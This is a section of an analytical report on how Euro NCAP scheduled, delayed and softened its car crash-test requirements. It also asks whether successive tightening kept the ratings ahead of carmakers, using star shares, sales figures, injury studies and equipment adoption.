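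## Negotiating the schedule: costs, delays and softened requirements

Carmakers will plan around an announced test only if they expect it to arrive on time. The table compares the dates in the 2017 roadmap from Euro NCAP with the later protocols and announcements. It includes the moving-barrier test, which came from the previous roadmap, and a review of the whiplash tests that Euro NCAP had already postponed:

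| Item | Promised | Actual | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 2020 | Simple version in 2020, fuller one in 2023 | Planned in phases, then a one-year delay for the pandemic |
| Child presence detection | 2022 | 2023 | Pandemic |
| Revised pedestrian leg and cyclist head tests | 2022 | 2023 | Pandemic |
| AEB in head-on collisions | 2022 | 2023, with fewer points planned | Pandemic, and possibly a shortage of systems or test tools |
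| Whiplash review | 2018 | 2020 | Slow progress on United Nations rules |
| Communication between vehicles | 2024 | Mostly left to 2029 or later | No agreed standard and too few equipped vehicles |
| Moving-barrier frontal test | 2020 | 2020 | On time |

A single decision moved three of these items, along with the second phase of driver monitoring, from 2022 to 2023, so counting them as four separate failures would be misleading. Euro NCAP then kept the new date. The first version of the fuller driver monitoring protocol (Euro NCAP, 2021) is dated November 2021, 14 months before it took effect. The new leg impactor appears in Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol VRU* (2023), and ANCAP had published its version for 2023 in July 2021.

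The working group for the moving-barrier test released the final protocols in 2018, before the pandemic could interrupt the work. Euro NCAP (2020) presented the test in May 2020, although the laboratories had paused testing for several months.

Euro NCAP introduced driver monitoring on schedule in 2020 only because the first version required so little. Under the July 2019 protocol, a carmaker submitted a dossier on its system and its own tests, and Euro NCAP's secretariat decided whether to award a single point. The sections on detecting the driver's state and responding to it contained only a note that they would follow in 2022. The 2023 protocol added separate requirements for distraction, fatigue and an unresponsive driver, and laboratories began to spot-check the carmaker's data. An audit that recorded only the year of introduction would count driver monitoring as on time, even though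 buyers waited three more years for independent tests.

Communication between vehicles was delayed the most. In 2017 carmakers were divided between a short-range radio standard and a newer one based on mobile networks, and Euro NCAP expected most of the technical uncertainty to be resolved by 2024. It included some warnings of local hazards in its speed assistance tests, but its 2023 review left most of the technology until 2029 or later.

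The delay to the whiplash review is harder to justify. Euro NCAP postponed the review because a United Nations working group had made limited progress, even though Euro NCAP exists partly to move faster than the law. The delay probably did little harm, since the main result of the review was a simpler test.

Euro NCAP can also delay a star threshold without changing the date of any test. In June 2018 it announced that five stars would require a score of 70 per cent for vulnerable road users from 2020. Five months later it withdrew that increase, so the higher threshold was not due until 2022, and the pandemic then delayed it to 2023. Only one of the three years of delay was due to the pandemic. The version history lists the 2018 withdrawal but gives no reason for it.

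### The June 2020 amendments

In June 2020 Euro NCAP's board amended the rating plan it had approved two years earlier, extending the 2020–2021 rating period to the end of 2022 and moving the next set of tests to 2023. Euro NCAP gave the pandemic's effect on carmakers and protocol development as the main reason, but also cited what it had learned about the availability of some new safety systems and test tools. Euro NCAP had halved the compatibility penalty for the introductory period, so the extra year appears to have prolonged that concession.

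The board also lowered the impact score a car needs before its crash-avoidance points for vulnerable road users count, from the 22 of 36 points set in the 2018 plan to 18. Euro NCAP did not expect new results until after the summer, so it had probably rated few cars, if any, under the stricter rule.

The cut could make a large difference to a car's score. Suppose a car earned 20 of the 36 impact points and 14 of the 18 crash-avoidance points. Under the original prerequisite, the 14 points would not count, and the car would score 20 out of 54, or 37 per cent, enough for only two stars in this area. Under the amended rule, it would score 34 out of 54, or just under 63 per cent, enough for five.

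The pandemic explains the new dates better than it explains the lower prerequisite. Carmakers that had lost months of development time needed a later deadline, but the board kept the lower prerequisite for 2023 and 2024 as well, and the 2026 scheme also requires half the impact points. Euro NCAP gave no separate reason for the cut. One argument for it is that the old rule gave a car just short of 22 points no credit for a braking system that might prevent the collision, though this was equally true when Euro NCAP chose 22 points in 2018.

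Other amendments were more mixed. The board cut the planned head-on AEB test from three points to one and gave the other two points to tests of rear-end and crossing collisions between cars. It dropped a planned test in which a motorcycle crosses at a junction and replaced it with one in which the car approaches a motorcycle from behind. But it also added two situations involving cyclists, one with a turning car and one with an opening car door.

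In its 2022 roadmap, Euro NCAP acknowledged that negotiations, as well as the pandemic, had changed the 2023 tests. It wrote that it had needed to postpone several items to a later revision and had sometimes softened requirements to make a new technology easier to introduce. It did not list the items or say who had asked for the changes. It still expected the 2023 requirements to be "insurmountable for some manufacturers", so the negotiations had not removed everything carmakers found difficult.

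### What carmakers object to

The most basic objection is that the law already requires enough. In Autocar's *Euro NCAP standards threatening small, affordable cars*, from April 2025, Citroën's head Thierry Koskas said governments set the necessary safety rules and he saw no need to go further. Denis Le Vot, then head of Dacia, said his company followed the regulations and cared about crash protection but was not trying to earn more stars. Both argued that they could not fit the equipment needed for five stars and keep their cars cheap. Dacia's Duster, which cost about £18,000 in Britain, had three stars.

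Koskas also objected to the pace of change. He said the previous Citroën C3 had four stars but would get none under the current tests, although the car had not become less safe. A carmaker that wants to keep its rating has to pay to alter a model it has already developed. He also complained that drivers dislike some of the required systems, and said he switched one off every time he drove his own Citroën because it was annoying.

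Richard Billyeald, a Euro NCAP board member who also works for the insurers' research centre Thatcham, replied that the law has to set a low minimum and that Euro NCAP exists to show what technology can achieve beyond it. He accepted that this is harder for companies selling cheap cars, and suggested they could concentrate on making their systems easier to use. He also agreed that drivers should not want to turn the systems off. Of the industry's objections, this one has most clearly influenced the rating, since Euro NCAP now assesses whether drivers accept a car's warnings and interventions.

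Under the weakest-area rule, a small saving can lose a car a star. In Auto Express' *One-star Euro NCAP rating for new Dacia Jogger doesn’t faze manufacturer*, a Dacia representative said the company had lost a few per cent because some extra electronics would have cost too much. That left the seven-seat Jogger with one star, when a five-seat version would have got two. Dacia thought the lost star exaggerated the difference between the two versions. Euro NCAP could answer that an average would let a carmaker hide a weak result behind good results elsewhere.

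Carmakers have also taken their concerns about small cars to lawmakers. *Automotive Omnibus*, from the European carmakers' association ACEA, proposes amendments to strengthen the benefits of a separate category for small cars in EU law. The proposal concerns legal requirements, not Euro NCAP's star thresholds, which are the same for cars of every size. Lower thresholds for small cars would ease the pressure on their prices, but buyers could no longer assume that five stars meant the same thing for a small car as for a larger one.

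### Does the fifth star make cars expensive?

Euro NCAP's officials say tougher ratings need not raise prices much. In *Safety tech not making new cars too expensive, says Euro NCAP* (Smy), technical director Richard Schram argued that fitting a safety system to large numbers of cars makes it cheaper. Secretary General Michiel van Ratingen said buyers could find a five-star car in every class. He also described three-star cars as safe, though less safe than four- or five-star cars.

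Van Ratingen also said that the plans for 2026 and 2029 depend less on new hardware and more on making existing sensors work together, according to the Miami Herald's *Safety Regulator Says Carmakers Should Stop Blaming Tech for Rising Car Prices*. This would help a company that already fits a camera and radar much more than one that left them out to save money, which would have to buy the hardware before it could improve the software.

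Neither side has said how much it costs to raise a particular small car from three stars to five, the figure that would settle the argument. A five-star car in every class shows that the requirements are technically achievable, but such a car may cost thousands of euros more than its cheapest rival. Euro NCAP reported in September 2026 that three Chinese models, the AION UT, Geely E2 and Leapmotor B05, had earned five stars under that year's rules. These ratings weaken any claim that only established premium brands can earn five stars, but they do not show how much the safety equipment added to the cars' prices.

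Some costs also matter more to some carmakers than to others. Engineering and test costs are roughly fixed for each model, so a company that sells many cars can spread them widely. Dacia can do this with the Sandero, which was Europe's best-selling car when it had only two stars, according to Autocar's *Dacia to keep car prices low by avoiding "useless" features*. For a model like that, the cost of the equipment in each car probably matters more than the cost of development.

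The Dacia Duster and the Suzuki Swift got three stars in July 2024, and both received the lowest grade for protecting occupants thrown across the car in a side impact, Which?'s *Revealed* reported. A shortage of driver aids cannot explain that grade, though Dacia has presented its low ratings mainly as a refusal to pay for electronic aids. Van Ratingen warned of a growing split between brands and said that direct rivals of the two cars were considerably safer.

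The Dacia Sandero's sales show that a carmaker can ignore the top rating and still succeed, which gives the industry some bargaining power. If many companies did the same, five stars would influence fewer buying decisions and Euro NCAP would have less to offer the others. According to Schram, this has not happened. He said that Dacia now aims for three stars and that he knew of no carmaker that had given up altogether. But raising the five-star threshold gives a carmaker aiming for three stars little reason to improve unless the three-star threshold rises too.

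### Two years or three

Euro NCAP's own costs are one argument for a slower cycle. WardsAuto reported that the list price of one advanced female crash-test dummy exceeds 1.3 million euros. Laboratories need time to buy such equipment and check that it gives consistent results, and new braking tests may require changes to the test tracks. Carmakers may also unfairly lose a star if a rushed protocol produces a faulty measurement.

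When Euro NCAP adopted the three-year cycle, it made an existing delay permanent. The pandemic had already stretched the interval between the 2020 and 2023 revisions to three years, and the next major revision came in 2026. Had Euro NCAP returned to a two-year cycle, the revision after 2023 would have come in 2025. In its 2017 roadmap, Euro NCAP had expected to complete the change to a new kind of rating by that year.

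The main drawback is that a weak test can stay in use longer. Suppose Euro NCAP can change a test only at a scheduled revision and must publish the new protocol 14 months beforehand, as it did for driver monitoring in 2023. If it discovers a flaw less than 14 months before a revision, it has to wait for the following one. For a flaw discovered at a random time, the wait averages 14 months plus half the interval between revisions, and can be as long as 14 months plus the whole interval.

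| Interval between revisions | Average wait for a correction | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 months | 26 months |
| 2 years | 26 months | 38 months |
| 3 years | 32 months | 50 months |

These figures leave out the time needed to develop a better test. Moving from a two-year cycle to a three-year cycle adds six months to the average wait and a year to the longest one. With a three-year cycle, halving the notice to seven months would cut the average wait to 25 months, slightly less than under the old two-year cycle. The test would then stay the same for longer, but carmakers would have less time to prepare for each change.

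Euro NCAP can still correct a test between revisions, as it did in July 2026 with version 1.2 of its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026). Such corrections work best for measurement errors and loopholes that do not require a redesign. If a whole test has become too easy, suddenly raising the requirements would penalise companies that had relied on the published rules, so Euro NCAP has good reason to wait.

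A three-year cycle also makes missing a deadline more serious. Once communication between vehicles had missed the 2026 revision, the next scheduled opportunity was 2029. This may tempt Euro NCAP to include a test before it is ready, or encourage carmakers to press harder for a postponement, since each postponement gives them more time.

Carmakers do not always need so long to adapt. eeNews Europe reported that companies new to the European market adjusted quickly to the five-star requirements in 2024, when the rules did not change. Those companies were designing new models and could build in the requirements from the start, which is easier than altering a car already on sale. The argument for a three-year interval is therefore stronger for structural changes than for software. Euro NCAP could keep that interval for crash tests and revise the robustness variations for braking systems every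 year, if it announced the range of possible conditions in advance.

### What the industry gives and gets

When Euro NCAP launched the 2022 roadmap, Van Ratingen called collaboration with industry essential. Carmakers' most useful contribution is information about unreleased products. Euro NCAP cannot easily tell from outside whether a sensor will be ready in three years or what a change to a car's structure would involve. It also needs carmakers' cooperation to use computer simulations, because only they have detailed models of their cars.

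Consultation also lets Euro NCAP act without new legislation. Van Ratingen told WardsAuto that the American government's rating programme was at a disadvantage because its decisions had to pass through Congress. He has an interest in the comparison, but the difference he described is real. Euro NCAP's board can raise a threshold by vote, though this only has an effect if carmakers still care enough about the stars to respond.

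In return, carmakers get advance knowledge and a chance to argue for changes before the public sees the rules. The 2017 roadmap describes meetings with industry about Euro NCAP's first ideas. The 2022 roadmap does not name any organisation representing cyclists or pedestrians among those Euro NCAP had met. Euro NCAP's members include governments and consumer groups that can speak for cyclists and pedestrians. Even so, the companies that save money from a delay to the cyclist tests can argue for it themselves, while the people who might be injured because of the delay cannot ask for a meeting, since they do not know in advance who they are.

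Carmakers and their suppliers have different interests, however. According to Lenné, who works for both Monash University and the supplier Seeing Machines, the driver monitoring protocol came out of work with experts from both groups. Full marks for driver monitoring required sensors that observe the driver directly, which benefits the companies that sell them. Suppliers may therefore push for an earlier or more demanding test, while carmakers ask for a later or cheaper one. Euro NCAP can use their disagreement to judge what is feasible, but both groups could favour a test that raises equipment sales over a cheaper measure that would prevent more injuries.

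Euro NCAP has some protection against pressure from the companies that pay for tests. Its *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2019) required each member to sponsor at least one model a year. With today's sixteen members, that would guarantee sixteen models a year, compared with the 41 new models Euro NCAP tested in 2024. Carmakers therefore cannot stop all testing by withholding money, but the rule gives them no reason to be less forceful in discussions about the protocols.

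On balance, Euro NCAP gains more from consulting carmakers about whether and when a test is feasible than about how high the pass mark should be. It needs their knowledge of feasibility. But it already has years of test results to use in choosing a pass mark, and every carmaker has an interest in how high it is.

### Telling a justified delay from capture

Capture occurs when an organisation meant to judge an industry starts to serve that industry's interests. A single postponement proves very little, because an honest tester and a captured one would both say the test was not ready. An observer can learn more by checking whether the explanation fits the particular change.

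The pandemic is a credible reason for the delay. It affected laboratories as well as carmakers, and Euro NCAP announced a new date for the tests and introduced them in the year it had named. Smart Eye, a supplier that took part in the working group, also attributed the delay in driver monitoring to the pandemic in *What We Know About Euro NCAP's New Assessment Protocol*. Its account is useful support because a supplier had more to gain from an earlier test than from an excuse for a late one.

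The delay to communication between vehicles also has a good explanation, since one carmaker could not create a shared standard or equip other companies' vehicles. But Euro NCAP should be more cautious about delaying a test on the grounds that few cars have the technology, because carmakers partly control how many do. If they all hold back a system, its absence from the market becomes a reason to postpone the test that would have encouraged them to sell it. Competition makes this less likely, because one company could gain by introducing the system early. Before accepting that the technology is not ready, an observer should look for a working example anywhere in the world, including on expensive models.

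The cut in the pedestrian prerequisite looks more doubtful, because a temporary problem led to a lasting reduction. An observer could use published scores to count how many cars tested shortly before June 2020 had between 18 and 22 impact points, and which companies made them. If many cars from several makers fell in that range, Euro NCAP might have set the original figure too high. If only a few models did, and their makers had lobbied for the change, capture would be a more likely explanation. The observer would also need to know what the companies said in the negotiations, which Euro NCAP has not published.

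Euro NCAP could make its revisions much easier to follow by publishing a short entry each time it changes an announced date, threshold or test. The entry would include the original and new requirements, the evidence for the change, the organisations that asked for it, and either a date for restoring the original requirement or a reason for abandoning it. Carmakers could keep commercially sensitive details confidential, as long as Euro NCAP described the kind of evidence it had accepted. Without such entries, an outsider has to compare successive versions of long documents to discover that a figure has changed from 22 to 18.

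## Whether the scheduled tightening kept the tests ahead

Delays and softened requirements do the most damage if they let carmakers catch up with the tests. A test that is ahead of carmakers should separate good new cars from weaker ones. Cars that do well in it should protect people better on real roads, and the safety equipment it rewards should reach buyers sooner than the law would have required. A test can do one of these things without the others. For example, if every new car passed, the result would no longer help buyers choose, but the test might already have brought airbags into cars years before the law did.

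### Five-star ratings year by year

If each tightening put the tests ahead again, the share of cars with five stars should fall when the requirements rise and recover as carmakers adapt. Euro NCAP's annual results allow a partial check:

| Year | Change in requirements | Ratings | Five stars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | New scheme | – | – | 90% |
| 2010 | Higher thresholds | 29 | about 19 | 65% |
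| 2011 | Thresholds unchanged | 53 | 41 | 77% |
| 2012 | Higher pedestrian threshold | 36 | 26 | 72% |
| 2017 | None | 56 | 42 | 75% |
| 2019 | None | 55 | 41 | 75% |
| 2020 | New tests | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| 2021 | None | 33 | 22 | 67% |
| 2022 | None, revision delayed | 65 | 50 | 77% |
| 2023 | New tests and higher threshold | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| 2024 | None | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| 2025 | None | 108 | 76 | 70% |
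| 2026, three releases to November | New scheme | 16 | 14 | 88% |

The gaps in the data make it impossible to judge the 2016 and 2018 revisions this way. For 2018, The Sunday Post's *Euro NCAP's safest cars of 2018 revealed* reported that 20 of 23 cars had at least four stars, but did not give the share with five. The 2017 figures cover only new models and include second ratings for cars with optional safety packs.

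The expected fall and recovery appear clearly only once. Euro NCAP reported that the share of five-star cars dropped from 90 per cent in 2009 to 65 per cent in 2010, and took this as proof that its criteria had become tougher. Lambert (2009) had written in November of that year that Euro NCAP expected fewer five-star cars in the next group. By 2011 the share had risen to 77 per cent, according to the counts in Euro NCAP (2012).

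The next step had a smaller effect. When the pedestrian threshold rose from 40 to 60 per cent in 2012, the five-star share fell by about five points. That fall may overstate the effect, because Euro NCAP (2013) also covered a new category of vans, several of which did badly.

The share of five-star cars rose in 2020, 2023 and 2026, even though the requirements became harder in each of those years. The groups are small, so one or two cars can change the result. In 2020 Euro NCAP rated only 11 new models, and nine got five stars. If two of those nine had narrowly missed a threshold, the share would have been 64 per cent instead of 82.

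The pandemic delay kept the requirements the same for an extra year, an unplanned test of what happens without tightening. Euro NCAP wrote that carmakers had taken advantage of the additional year. In 2022 no car got fewer than four stars, and the five-star share was ten percentage points higher than in 2021. But Euro NCAP's *The year in numbers 2021* (2022) shows that Renault and its low-cost brand Dacia made all four of the cars that got two stars or fewer in 2021. Without those four, the five-star share in 2021 would have been 76 per cent, almost the same as in 2022, so the choice of cars tested probably mattered more than the extra year.

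### The rush before each deadline

The number of cars tested changes more consistently than the share with five stars:

| Revision | New models rated in the last year of the old rules | New models rated in the first year of the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 53 | 36 |
| 2018 | 51 | 23 |
| 2020 | 55 | 11 |
| 2023 | 65 | 17 |
| 2026 | 108 | 16 in three releases to November |

Carmakers nominate many of the car models tested and know the date of the next revision, so they can have a car rated while the easier rules still apply. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* attributes the record number of tests that year partly to the announcement of tighter protocols for 2026, and also mentions new brands and the growing number of electric and hybrid models.

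Other causes contributed, since the pandemic closed laboratories in 2020 and the first ratings under the 2026 rules came out only in July. Still, the number fell at all five revisions for which there are counts, which suggests that carmakers regularly bring tests forward when a tightening is announced. They have a good reason to, because a car that got five stars in December 2025 can keep them until the end of 2031.

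This rush also distorts the five-star share. The first cars tested under new rules tend to come from companies that are ready for them, while companies that expect to do badly have either had their cars tested under the old rules or can wait. Under the 2023 rules, the share was 82 per cent at first, then 68 and 70 per cent. If carmakers were gradually learning to pass, one would expect it to rise.

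### Why the share stays near three quarters

Pooling the ratings from each period reduces this distortion. About 73 per cent of cars got five stars in 2010 and 2011 together, 74 per cent from 2020 to 2022 and 71 per cent from 2023 to 2025. In 2012, 2017 and 2019, the share was between 72 and 75 per cent each year.

The requirements rose a great deal over that time. Euro NCAP (2011) listed the 2010 scores model by model, with 20 five-star entries counting a reassessed Kia Venga. Only eight of them reached the 60 per cent for pedestrian protection that five stars would require in 2012. A similar share of five-star cars in 2012 therefore meant better pedestrian scores.

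New designs also did much better than old ones under the tightened tests. In 2017, 75 per cent of ratings for new models had five stars, compared with 15 per cent for facelifted and older models under the same requirements, according to *2017*, Euro NCAP's summary of that year's results. If Euro NCAP had stopped revising its tests around the time the older cars were designed, many more of them would have kept the top rating, and buyers would have had less reason to prefer the newer ones.

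The simplest explanation for the steady share is that carmakers improved about as fast as Euro NCAP raised its requirements. That is an achievement compared with the old adult rating, which had moved towards saturation by 2007. But the share may also have stayed steady because the Ratings Group bases its thresholds on recent results and projections. If it sets requirements that most carmakers can meet on time, about the same proportion will meet them in each period, whether cars improve a lot or a little.

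With a share of three quarters, the stars also give buyers little help with most choices. If a buyer picks two of the 65 models from 2022 at random, there is a 64 per cent chance that both have the same number of stars. For the models from 2025, the chance is 57 per cent.

Whether this is success or saturation depends on how much cars with the same rating still differ in how well they protect people. In 2010, the BMW 5 Series and the Citroën C4 both got five stars, though the BMW scored 78 per cent for pedestrian protection and the Citroën 43. The stars no longer showed buyers a large difference that the tests still measured.

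### The first results under the 2026 rules

Most cars tested under the new scheme so far have also earned five stars. Euro NCAP gave five stars to both cars in the first group, in July 2026, and to three of four cars with standard equipment in September. Auto24's *Дев'ять відмінників та один невдаха* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the November results, lists five stars for nine of ten cars.

Below the stars, the new parts of the rating separate cars much better than the old ones. For the six cars from July and September with standard equipment, the scores were as follows:

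| Stage | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 58 | 79 | 21 |
| Crash avoidance | 66 | 89 | 23 |
| Crash protection | 86 | 93 | 7 |
| Post-crash safety | 88 | 95 | 7 |

In the road test of speed-limit recognition, the BMW iX3 identified the limit correctly in 86 per cent of cases, the ZEEKR 7GT in 79 per cent and the AION UT in 68 per cent. The ZEEKR did best of the six cars overall but scored poorly for its controls because many of them are on a touchscreen. The Geely E2 braked well in some emergency situations but lost significant points in others. But in the crash tests, the BMW and the ZEEKR both got full marks for side impact, where scores were already close to the maximum before the first roadmap.

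Under the 2027 and 2028 thresholds, some of these differences would show in the star ratings. With unchanged scores, the Geely E2, the Leapmotor B05 and the AION UT would drop to four stars in 2027, and only the ZEEKR would still have five in 2028.

New models may do far better than projected, as they did in 2009. But the projection shows that the scheme can separate cars again if carmakers do not improve, although its first-year thresholds are too low to do so.

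### Cars tested and cars sold

A rating helps road users only if people buy the car. According to ETSC's *Europe's car safety framework needs 'overhaul'* (2016), only about half of the new cars sold in 2013 had earned five stars in the tests from 2010 to 2013. A Euro NCAP presentation hosted by ETSC put the five-star share of sales at 73 per cent in the first quarter of 2016, and Williams (2017), in *Euro NCAP Roadmap 2025*, gave 74 per cent for the whole year.

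Part of the increase probably comes from how the cars were counted. The 2013 figure left out models that earned their stars in 2009, while by 2016 almost every popular model had received the combined rating. The share hardly changed afterwards. Among cars with a valid rating, five-star models made up 76 per cent of sales in 2017, 71 per cent in 2019, 75 per cent in 2020, 73 per cent in 2021 and 71 per cent in 2022.

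These shares combine star ratings from different years. Euro NCAP's *The year in numbers 2019* (2020) reported that about half of the 27.2 million cars sold between January 2018 and October 2019 were models rated before 2016. Many of those models lacked standard emergency braking. If such a car earned five stars under older rules, it still counts as a success in the sales figures.

Sales also change for reasons unrelated to the tests. ETSC found that taxes favouring low-emission cars in Denmark and the Netherlands had increased sales of models with lower safety ratings, so a falling five-star share of sales would not necessarily mean that Euro NCAP had made its tests harder to pass.

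### Do better ratings go with fewer injuries?

Researchers studying whether highly rated cars protect people better have to consider that the cars' owners may drive differently. Someone who chooses a car for its safety may also keep to the speed limit and avoid driving when tired.

Lie and Tingvall, who produced the early estimate that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer, reduced this problem with a paired comparison. They compared the injuries in the two cars involved in each collision, so the road and weather were the same for both drivers.

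Suppose researchers have records of 1,000 collisions between a highly rated car and another car. Both drivers were injured in 200 of them, only the driver of the highly rated car in 150, and only the other driver in 300. Drivers of the highly rated cars were therefore injured in 350 collisions and the other drivers in 500. The relative risk is 350 divided by 500, or 0.7, so drivers of the highly rated cars were 30 per cent less likely to be injured.

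If a car is so heavy or stiff that it injures more people in the other vehicle, the second number rises and the method makes the first car look safer, even though its own driver is no better protected. Researchers can adjust for weight, but stiffness is harder to allow for. This matters particularly for Euro NCAP because its own frontal test encouraged stiffness in large cars.

Lie and Tingvall also estimated that the risk of severe or fatal injury fell by 12 per cent with each additional star. A team at Monash University used records of all kinds of crashes instead of pairs and found statistically significant differences between cars with one, two and four stars. Lie co-wrote the summary of these results with van Ratingen and colleagues, so it is not neutral.

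The evidence on pedestrians is more detailed. Pastor compared the injuries caused by cars with different pedestrian scores, using German accident records from 2009 to 2011. Strandroth and colleagues did the same with Swedish crashes from 2003 to 2010, combining police reports with hospital records to estimate lasting harm as well as deaths.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
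| Pastor | Car with 22 points instead of 5 | Death of the pedestrian | 35%, from 0.58% to 0.37% |
| Pastor | Car with 22 points instead of 5 | Serious injury | 16%, from 27.4% to 22.9% |
| Strandroth and colleagues | Medium instead of low score | Medical impairment of at least 1% | 17% |
| Strandroth and colleagues | Medium instead of low score | Medical impairment of at least 5% | 26% |
| Strandroth and colleagues | Medium instead of low score | Medical impairment of at least 10% | 38% |

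In Pastor's data, the difference is about two fewer deaths and 45 fewer serious injuries per 1,000 pedestrians. Strandroth and colleagues found the largest reduction for the most disabling injuries, but their result covers only urban roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h.

By Pastor's estimate, each extra pedestrian point went with a 2.5 per cent lower risk of death. In 2010 the BMW 5 Series and the Citroën C4 both had five stars, but the BMW had about 12.6 more of the 36 pedestrian points. If the relationship still held for scores as high as the BMW's, a pedestrian hit by the BMW would have been about 27 per cent less likely to die than one hit by the Citroën.

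Studies of individual systems are useful but narrower. Fildes and colleagues, with support from Euro NCAP and ANCAP, combined data from five European countries and Australia and found that low-speed AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 38 per cent. The effect did not differ significantly between towns and rural roads. This is good evidence that Euro NCAP chose a worthwhile technology to reward. But the study compared cars with and without AEB, so we cannot tell from it whether a car that scored 90 per cent in the AEB tests crashed less often than one that scored 60.

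Lie and colleagues studied seat-belt reminders by observing drivers in cities in six European countries. Among drivers who would not have worn a belt in a car without a reminder, about 80 per cent wore one in a car with a light and a loud sound signal. Euro NCAP's reminder requirements seem to have matched what works on drivers. Kullgren and colleagues compared whiplash seat tests from three programmes, including Euro NCAP's, with real crashes and found that better test results generally went with less permanent impairment.

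Other organisations are more cautious. ETSC concluded in 2016 that higher ratings went with a lower chance of death or serious injury on average, but not in all cases. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, also accepts the link but considers Euro NCAP's net effect hard to quantify, partly because new cars replace old ones slowly. In 2013, new five-star cars made up only 2.5 per cent of cars on European roads.

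### A fixed yardstick for the whole fleet

Most of these studies compare cars rated under similar rules. To find out whether cars kept improving while the rules changed, researchers need to score them all the same way. Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer did this for Germany in *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator*. Experts from BASt estimated how each change to the tests had affected the scores, and the team converted the old results to 2020 conditions.

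The researchers then matched the converted scores to the cars on the German register at the start of each year from 2014 to 2020. They found a match for about 70 per cent of the cars first registered since 2009 and estimated the scores of the rest. The average score rose in all four areas of the rating. It was highest for child protection and lowest for safety assistance.

This is better evidence of progress than the five-star share, because the measure stays the same. It still depends on Euro NCAP's own tests, so it cannot rule out that carmakers designed to the test.

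Bäumer and colleagues compared Euro NCAP scores with official accident statistics. In every area, higher scores went with fewer injured people or fewer cars in accidents. A 1 per cent rise in the overall score went with a fall of about 0.7 per cent in accident costs. The link is encouraging, but a fleet with higher scores is also a newer fleet, and newer cars have better tyres, brakes and lights, which the rating may not measure. Better roads or calmer driving over the same years could also account for some of the fall.

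Deaths across Europe raise the same difficulty. ETSC's *How safe are new cars sold in the EU?* (2016) reports that car occupant deaths fell from 27,700 in 2001 to 12,345 in 2012, or 55 per cent, while deaths of other road users fell by 41 per cent. If speed enforcement and better roads had helped everyone equally, occupant deaths would have fallen by 41 per cent, to about 16,300, without better protection inside cars. That protection could then explain at most the remaining difference of roughly 4,000 deaths a year. But the gap also depends on seat-belt enforcement, which helps only occupants, and on changes in how much people walk, cycle or ride motorcycles. Some of the improvement in cars also came from the crash tests that the law began to require in 1998.

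All this evidence arrives late. Most of the crashes that Strandroth and colleagues studied happened before Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings in 2009. Euro NCAP wrote in early 2020 that the benefits of the latest safety technology might take many years to show up in European statistics. By the time researchers can check whether five stars under the 2023 rules protected people better than five stars under the 2020 rules, Euro NCAP will probably have revised the tests again.

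### Equipment before the law required it

Euro NCAP can see much sooner which equipment carmakers fit. The table compares the year in which it began to reward each system with how many of the models it rated had that system as standard:

| System | First rewarded | Standard on rated models | Required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 2009 | At least 83% in 2010, on some or all versions | New models from 2012, all new cars from 2014 |
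| AEB between cars | 2014 | 73% in 2017, 91% in 2019 | From 2022 |
| AEB for pedestrians | 2016 | 61% in 2017, 85% in 2019 | 2022 at the earliest |
| AEB for cyclists | 2018 | 80% in 2019 | 2022 at the earliest |
| Lane support | 2014 | 55% in 2017, 100% in 2019 | From 2022 |
| Centre airbags | 2020, through the far-side test | 58% in 2021, 72% in 2022 | No requirement |

The figure for stability control comes from the 2010 scores. A car with no credit for the system could earn at most 57 per cent for safety assistance, and 24 of the 29 ratings were above that. The true number of cars with stability control could be higher, since a car that had it could still score 57 per cent or less by losing points elsewhere.

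In every case, most of the models Euro NCAP rated had the equipment before a legal deadline, but Euro NCAP may deserve more credit for some systems than for others. When it began to reward stability control in 2009, carmakers already knew that the law would require it. They may have fitted it early because they were designing cars that would still be on sale in 2012. The rating gave them another reason to fit it early, and could count against those that waited. In 2011, Euro NCAP gave the Kia Picanto four stars, fewer than any other car in its group, and noted that stability control was not standard across the range.

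The case is stronger for AEB. In June 2012, when few carmakers offered it, Euro NCAP announced that AEB would enter the rating. Of the cars Euro NCAP rated in 2015, more than 70 per cent offered it, as standard or as an option. In March 2016 ETSC was still asking the EU to make it compulsory. Carmakers therefore knew when AEB would earn them points well before they knew when the law would require it.

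AEB for cyclists spread even faster, reaching 80 per cent of rated models in the second year that Euro NCAP rewarded it. Most of these cars had AEB for pedestrians too, and a company that already fits the sensors can add cyclist detection more cheaply than one starting from nothing. Carmakers had also known about the test since the second roadmap, though Euro NCAP may have picked a technology they were about to introduce anyway.

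Centre airbags, which stop occupants from being thrown across the car or into each other, are a clearer example because no legal deadline could have encouraged carmakers to fit them. Euro NCAP described them as a new feature in 2021 and found them as standard on 19 of 33 new models. A year later, it put the share at 72 per cent. The new far-side test probably had some influence, since so many companies added the same airbag within two years of its introduction. Buyer demand seems a less likely reason, because few buyers would notice an airbag between the front seats in a showroom.

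Carmakers also tend to fit only what the points require. In 2022, driver monitoring earned a single point, and the first version of the test accepted indirect methods. The points had quickly spread drowsiness detection to 61 of 65 new models, but most used the cheaper method of inferring it from steering or the car's position in its lane. Only nine used direct eye tracking, alone or with another method.

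A change in the points may even make some equipment less common. Active bonnets, which lift to cushion a pedestrian's head, were standard on 27 per cent of new models in 2017 and available on 18 per cent of the cars rated in 2019. Over the same period, crash avoidance's share of the pedestrian points grew. Those percentages represent only 14 and 10 cars, however, so the mix of models could also explain the fall.

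Sensor prices fell throughout this period, and carmakers wanted the same cameras and radars for assisted driving, which buyers will pay for. AEB could have become common without a rating. But van Ratingen and colleagues noted in 2016 that few buyers chose crash-avoidance systems as options, so the rating probably sped up adoption most through its standard-equipment rule.

The rule did not reach every buyer. ETSC argued that relying on a voluntary rating had left too many people without the latest technology, and that a car meeting only the legal minimum would have got no stars in 2016. Ratings can get a system into most new models early, but a legal requirement is needed for companies that are willing to lose stars.

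### The comparison nobody has made

Even strong evidence that Euro NCAP improved cars would not prove that announcing its requirements years ahead was the right way to do it. That would require comparing announced with unannounced tightening, which no study has done. Euro NCAP has always given some notice, and all carmakers in Europe receive it at about the same time.

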